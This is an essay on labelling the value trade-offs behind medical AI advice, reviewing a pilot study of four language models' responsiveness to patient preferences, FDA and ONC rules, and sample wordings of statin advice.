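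In one case, a young woman is in hospital with heart problems from anorexia and refuses food supplements. Her doctors must decide whether to feed her through a tube against her will. Among clinicians, 53% put preventing harm first and 47% put her autonomy first, and 14 language models also disagreed with each other. The label would be more informative if it showed how divided each group was as well as what the majority chose. If it reported only majorities, a system that recommended the tube would match the clinicians, even though nearly half of them put her autonomy first.

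The library would need many cases to give precise results. If a system put autonomy first in 12 of 20 cases, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. With 240 of 400 cases, the range would narrow to about 55% to 65%.

Kohane, Wolf and colleagues distinguish allocation, which concerns budgets and business models, from decisions made for an individual patient. They imagine a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that charges for each service recommends an MRI scan, while an insurer's system advises him to wait. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so the man can't tell from the advice alone that money influenced it.

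Payment terms like these already matter in a Medicare pilot, where AI companies help decide whether to approve treatments in advance and get part of their pay from the savings on denials. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%. These figures don't prove that the payment terms affected the AI, which may have passed doubtful requests to clinicians, but a hospital or patient would want to know about the terms.

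The distinction also helps to decide which trade-offs a patient should be able to change. He can tell a model how much a daily pill would bother him. The model should show him the price his health service pays per QALY but not let him change it, because other patients share the budget.

It is unclear who would maintain the label. According to the proposal, which grew out of a conference in Maine in September 2025, no existing organisation had the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. The HMS Center for Bioethics at Harvard Medical School lists Microsoft, Amazon's AWS and Palantir among the conference's supporters. Companies like these may have useful knowledge, but a body that labels their products would need to be independent of them.

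Whoever maintained the label would also have to keep replacing the test cases, because popular tests tend to end up in developers' training data. Each label would need to specify the model's version and settings, since Yamin and colleagues found that changing only the reasoning level altered how models weighed a missed emergency. A label would describe what a system does, but not where it got its values.

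### A pilot with two patients

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tried to produce the kind of data such a label would contain. Software extracted 22 short cases from 98,759 notes about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The pilot used two of these cases. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

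Four models answered each of two cases 13 times, for a total of 104 trials. In one of the 13 versions of a case, the patient stated no preference. In each of the other 12, the patient made a different statement. The statements formed six opposing pairs, about autonomy, quality or length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural or conventional remedies. For example, in one version the patient was willing to take higher risks for a chance of a better outcome, and in another the patient wanted the safest option even if it might help less. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). For eight of the 12 statements, Basu had predicted whether the rating would rise or fall.

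| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a preference | Changes in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

The models marked the patient's values as acknowledged every time, yet their ratings moved by only 13% to 27% of the four-point maximum. (Basu's text also gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't match his results.) Basu warns that a doctor could be reassured by a model that mentions a patient's values without really acting on them. The worry is reasonable, but the perfect score is weak evidence for it, because the prompt told the models to take preferences into account explicitly and then asked them to mark "true" or "false" for whether they had acknowledged those preferences.

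The small changes are not necessarily a fault either. Four of the statements, such as wanting to hear all the options, give no reason for more or less aggressive treatment, but they count towards the average. Without them, the average change rises from 0.5–1.1 points to about 0.7–1.2. Claude and Gemini also started at 2, so they could move down by only one point. When the patient wanted to live as long as possible or was willing to take risks, both moved up by an average of two points. Some advice also shouldn't change much. For example, a doctor should investigate chest discomfort even if the patient prefers natural remedies.

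Two patients are far too few for a label. GPT-5.2's default of 3.5 is the average of a 4 for the heart patient and a 3 for the cancer patient. Basu concludes that labels need separate scores for each specialty. He may be right, but with one patient per specialty, the difference could be due to the patients rather than the specialties. He asked each question only once. No doctor checked the ratings, so Claude's 2 and GPT-5.2's 3 could mean equally aggressive treatment. The DeepSeek model ran on a Mac, so it was probably a smaller version. The pilot is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a ranking of models. Basu plans a larger study with 20 to 30 cases, repeated questions and a panel of clinicians.

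He also tried six ways to make GPT-5.2 respond more to preferences, using only the heart patient.

| Remedy | Average change after a preference | Changes in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values before answering | 0.58 | 4 of 8 |
| Score each treatment on several criteria | 0.92 | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what would change if the patient had opposite values | 0.92 | 4 of 8 |
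| Give examples of how values should change the advice | 0.92 | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second prompt audit the answer | 0.67 | 4 of 8 |
| Have the model report its own default values first | 0.92 | 5 of 8 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the two best remedies beat the original prompt by a single preference. The audit could not have helped, because Basu recorded the auditor's comments but never gave them to the model that wrote the advice. GPT-5.2 also started at 4 for this patient, which left it little room to become more aggressive.

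### What American rules require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. A 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions, one of which is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding FDA guidance document, describes how to meet this condition. It recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, identify sources such as guidelines by date or version, and show how the patient's details led to the recommendation.

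One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure. It qualifies because the developer names the guideline, the guideline describes the studies behind it, and the software shows how the patient fits the guideline's criteria. Naming a guideline is therefore not enough by itself. Software that recommends statins could presumably do the same by naming the 2026 American guideline and showing that a patient's risk of 8% is above the 5% cut-off. The FDA's recommendations don't include disclosing the trade-off behind the 5%, so a developer can probably meet this condition without doing so. A doctor might object that she can't review a cut-off properly without knowing why the panel chose it. The law's wording allows that argument, but the FDA's examples don't go that far.

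The FDA comes closer in an example about software that ranks cancer drugs. For the software to qualify, its developer must give the basis for the ranking. If the software ranked drugs by survival and ignored side effects, an honest explanation would reveal that choice.

Another condition is that the software must support a professional's judgement, not replace it. A list of options can meet this condition. Software that gives a single recommendation doesn't, but the FDA says it won't enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Deciding that only one option is appropriate can be a value judgement. At a risk of 8%, taking a statin and doing without one may both be reasonable, so a developer whose software said only "prescribe a statin" would have a weaker case for this exception.

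These exemptions cover software for professionals. Software that advises patients counts as a device, and the FDA deals with it under other policies. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the new guidance doesn't address tools for consumers. A man who asks a chatbot about statins therefore can't count on seeing even the information the FDA expects his doctor to get.

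Another agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) distinguishes between tools that follow written rules, often taken from consensus guidelines, and predictive tools, which learn relationships from data. A language model would presumably be a predictive tool even when it repeats a guideline. Since January 2025, certified software with predictive tools has had to give users access to 31 facts about each one, including who paid for it, what data it learned from and how well it performs. The list does not include how the tool weighs one harm against another.

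Even this requirement ends on 28 December 2026, under a rule that ONC finalised in October. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also no longer have to follow ONC's risk-management requirements for these tools. ONC's reasons included the cost of compliance and how rarely clinicians opened the information while treating patients. Most public comments on the requirement opposed removing it. Some commenters argued that the information's main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same information in their contracts. Hospitals could also use those contracts to ask developers to disclose a model's trade-offs.

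### One answer, three ways

Suppose the 60-year-old smoker lives in the United States and the PREVENT calculator puts his ten-year risk at 8%. He asks a model whether to take a statin. It could give him a bare recommendation:

> Yes, I'd recommend taking a statin to lower your risk of a heart attack or stroke.

It could add the source and the country:

> Yes, I'd recommend taking a statin. This follows the 2026 guideline from the American College of Cardiology and other US societies, which recommends one at a ten-year risk of 5% or more. Yours is 8% on the PREVENT calculator. Other countries use different cut-offs.

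Or it could give him what he needs to apply his own trade-off:

> Without a statin, about eight in 100 men with your risk will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. With one, about six will. Taking a pill every day for ten years would therefore give you about a 2-in-100 chance of avoiding a heart attack or stroke, and an extra 1-in-100 chance of diabetes, mainly if your blood sugar is already high. American cardiologists recommend a statin once the ten-year risk reaches 5%, where the chance of benefit is a little over 1 in 100. If 2 in 100 seems worth it to you, I'd recommend a statin. If you would want at least 3 in 100, I'd advise waiting until your risk reaches 12%.

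(All three leave out what is probably the best advice for a smoker, which is to stop.)

The bare answer has 16 words, the one with a source has 44 and the detailed one has 115. The bare answer is the easiest to understand, but it gives the man no way to notice a mistake. If the model had misread his risk as 18%, it would have given him the same sentence.

Naming the source lets him catch that error and see that the advice may not apply if he moves abroad, but it doesn't help him decide whether the cardiologists' trade-off suits him. A risk of 8% against a cut-off of 5% may make a statin sound necessary, although 98 of every 100 men like him would take it for ten years without avoiding a heart attack or stroke. The citation could also mislead him if the model's advice came from somewhere else.

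He can adapt only the detailed answer to his own priorities, but it contains more that could be wrong. If each of its seven figures about risks, benefits and cut-offs had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the answer would contain at least one mistake about 19% of the time. A model that gives the bare answer may depend on some of the same figures without showing them, so leaving them out doesn't make the advice safer. The bigger danger is that he misunderstands the figures. "Cuts your risk by a quarter" and "a 2-in-100 chance of avoiding a heart attack or stroke" describe the same benefit, but the first sounds much larger.

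The model must also act on the user's reply. Yamin and colleagues found that models told how to weigh two errors against each other often adjusted by the wrong amount, so a developer should test whether the model adjusts correctly before promising users that they can change the trade-off.

### Whether people want this much information

Most people who ask for medical advice want to know what to do, and may find a set of probabilities a burden. Some are ill or frightened, and others are bad with numbers. In one of Basu's 12 statements, the patient trusts the doctor's judgement and asks to keep the options simple. If a model explained thresholds to him so that his preferences could guide the decision, it would be ignoring his preference for simplicity. ONC's experience suggests that busy clinicians don't want extra information either.

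This is a good argument against giving everyone the detailed answer, but a model can disclose a trade-off much more briefly:

> Yes, I'd recommend a statin. It would give you about a 2-in-100 chance of avoiding a heart attack or stroke over ten years. If that doesn't seem worth a daily pill, it's reasonable to skip it.

This answer is 36 words long, which is shorter than the one that names the guideline, and it is more useful to someone deciding whether to take the pill. The model can give the source, the risk of diabetes and the calculations if the user asks. The FDA's guidance similarly recommends giving professionals the information most relevant to the decision first, with further detail available.

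A model can also leave out the trade-off when it wouldn't affect the decision. Suppose surveys showed that nearly everyone would take statins for ten years for a 4-in-100 chance of avoiding a heart attack or stroke, and hardly anyone would for less than 1 in 100. If a statin cuts risk by a quarter, those thresholds correspond to ten-year risks of 16% and 4%. The model could simply say "yes" to someone with a 25% risk and "no" to someone with a 2% risk, but for people between the thresholds it would also explain what the advice depends on. Guideline panels already do something similar when they distinguish strong recommendations from conditional ones.

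If a patient only wants to be told what to do and the decision affects only him, his country's guideline is a sensible default, as long as he can find out what the guideline assumes and change the default later.

Brief disclosure would work for regulation too, though the proposed label and Basu's pilot cover only medicine. Take the limit on a factory pollutant that would cost $80 million and prevent ten deaths each year. A model could tell an official that the limit is worth its cost if preventing a death is worth more than $8 million. She could use that sentence whatever value her agency places on a life, and anyone who disagreed with her decision would know which number to dispute.
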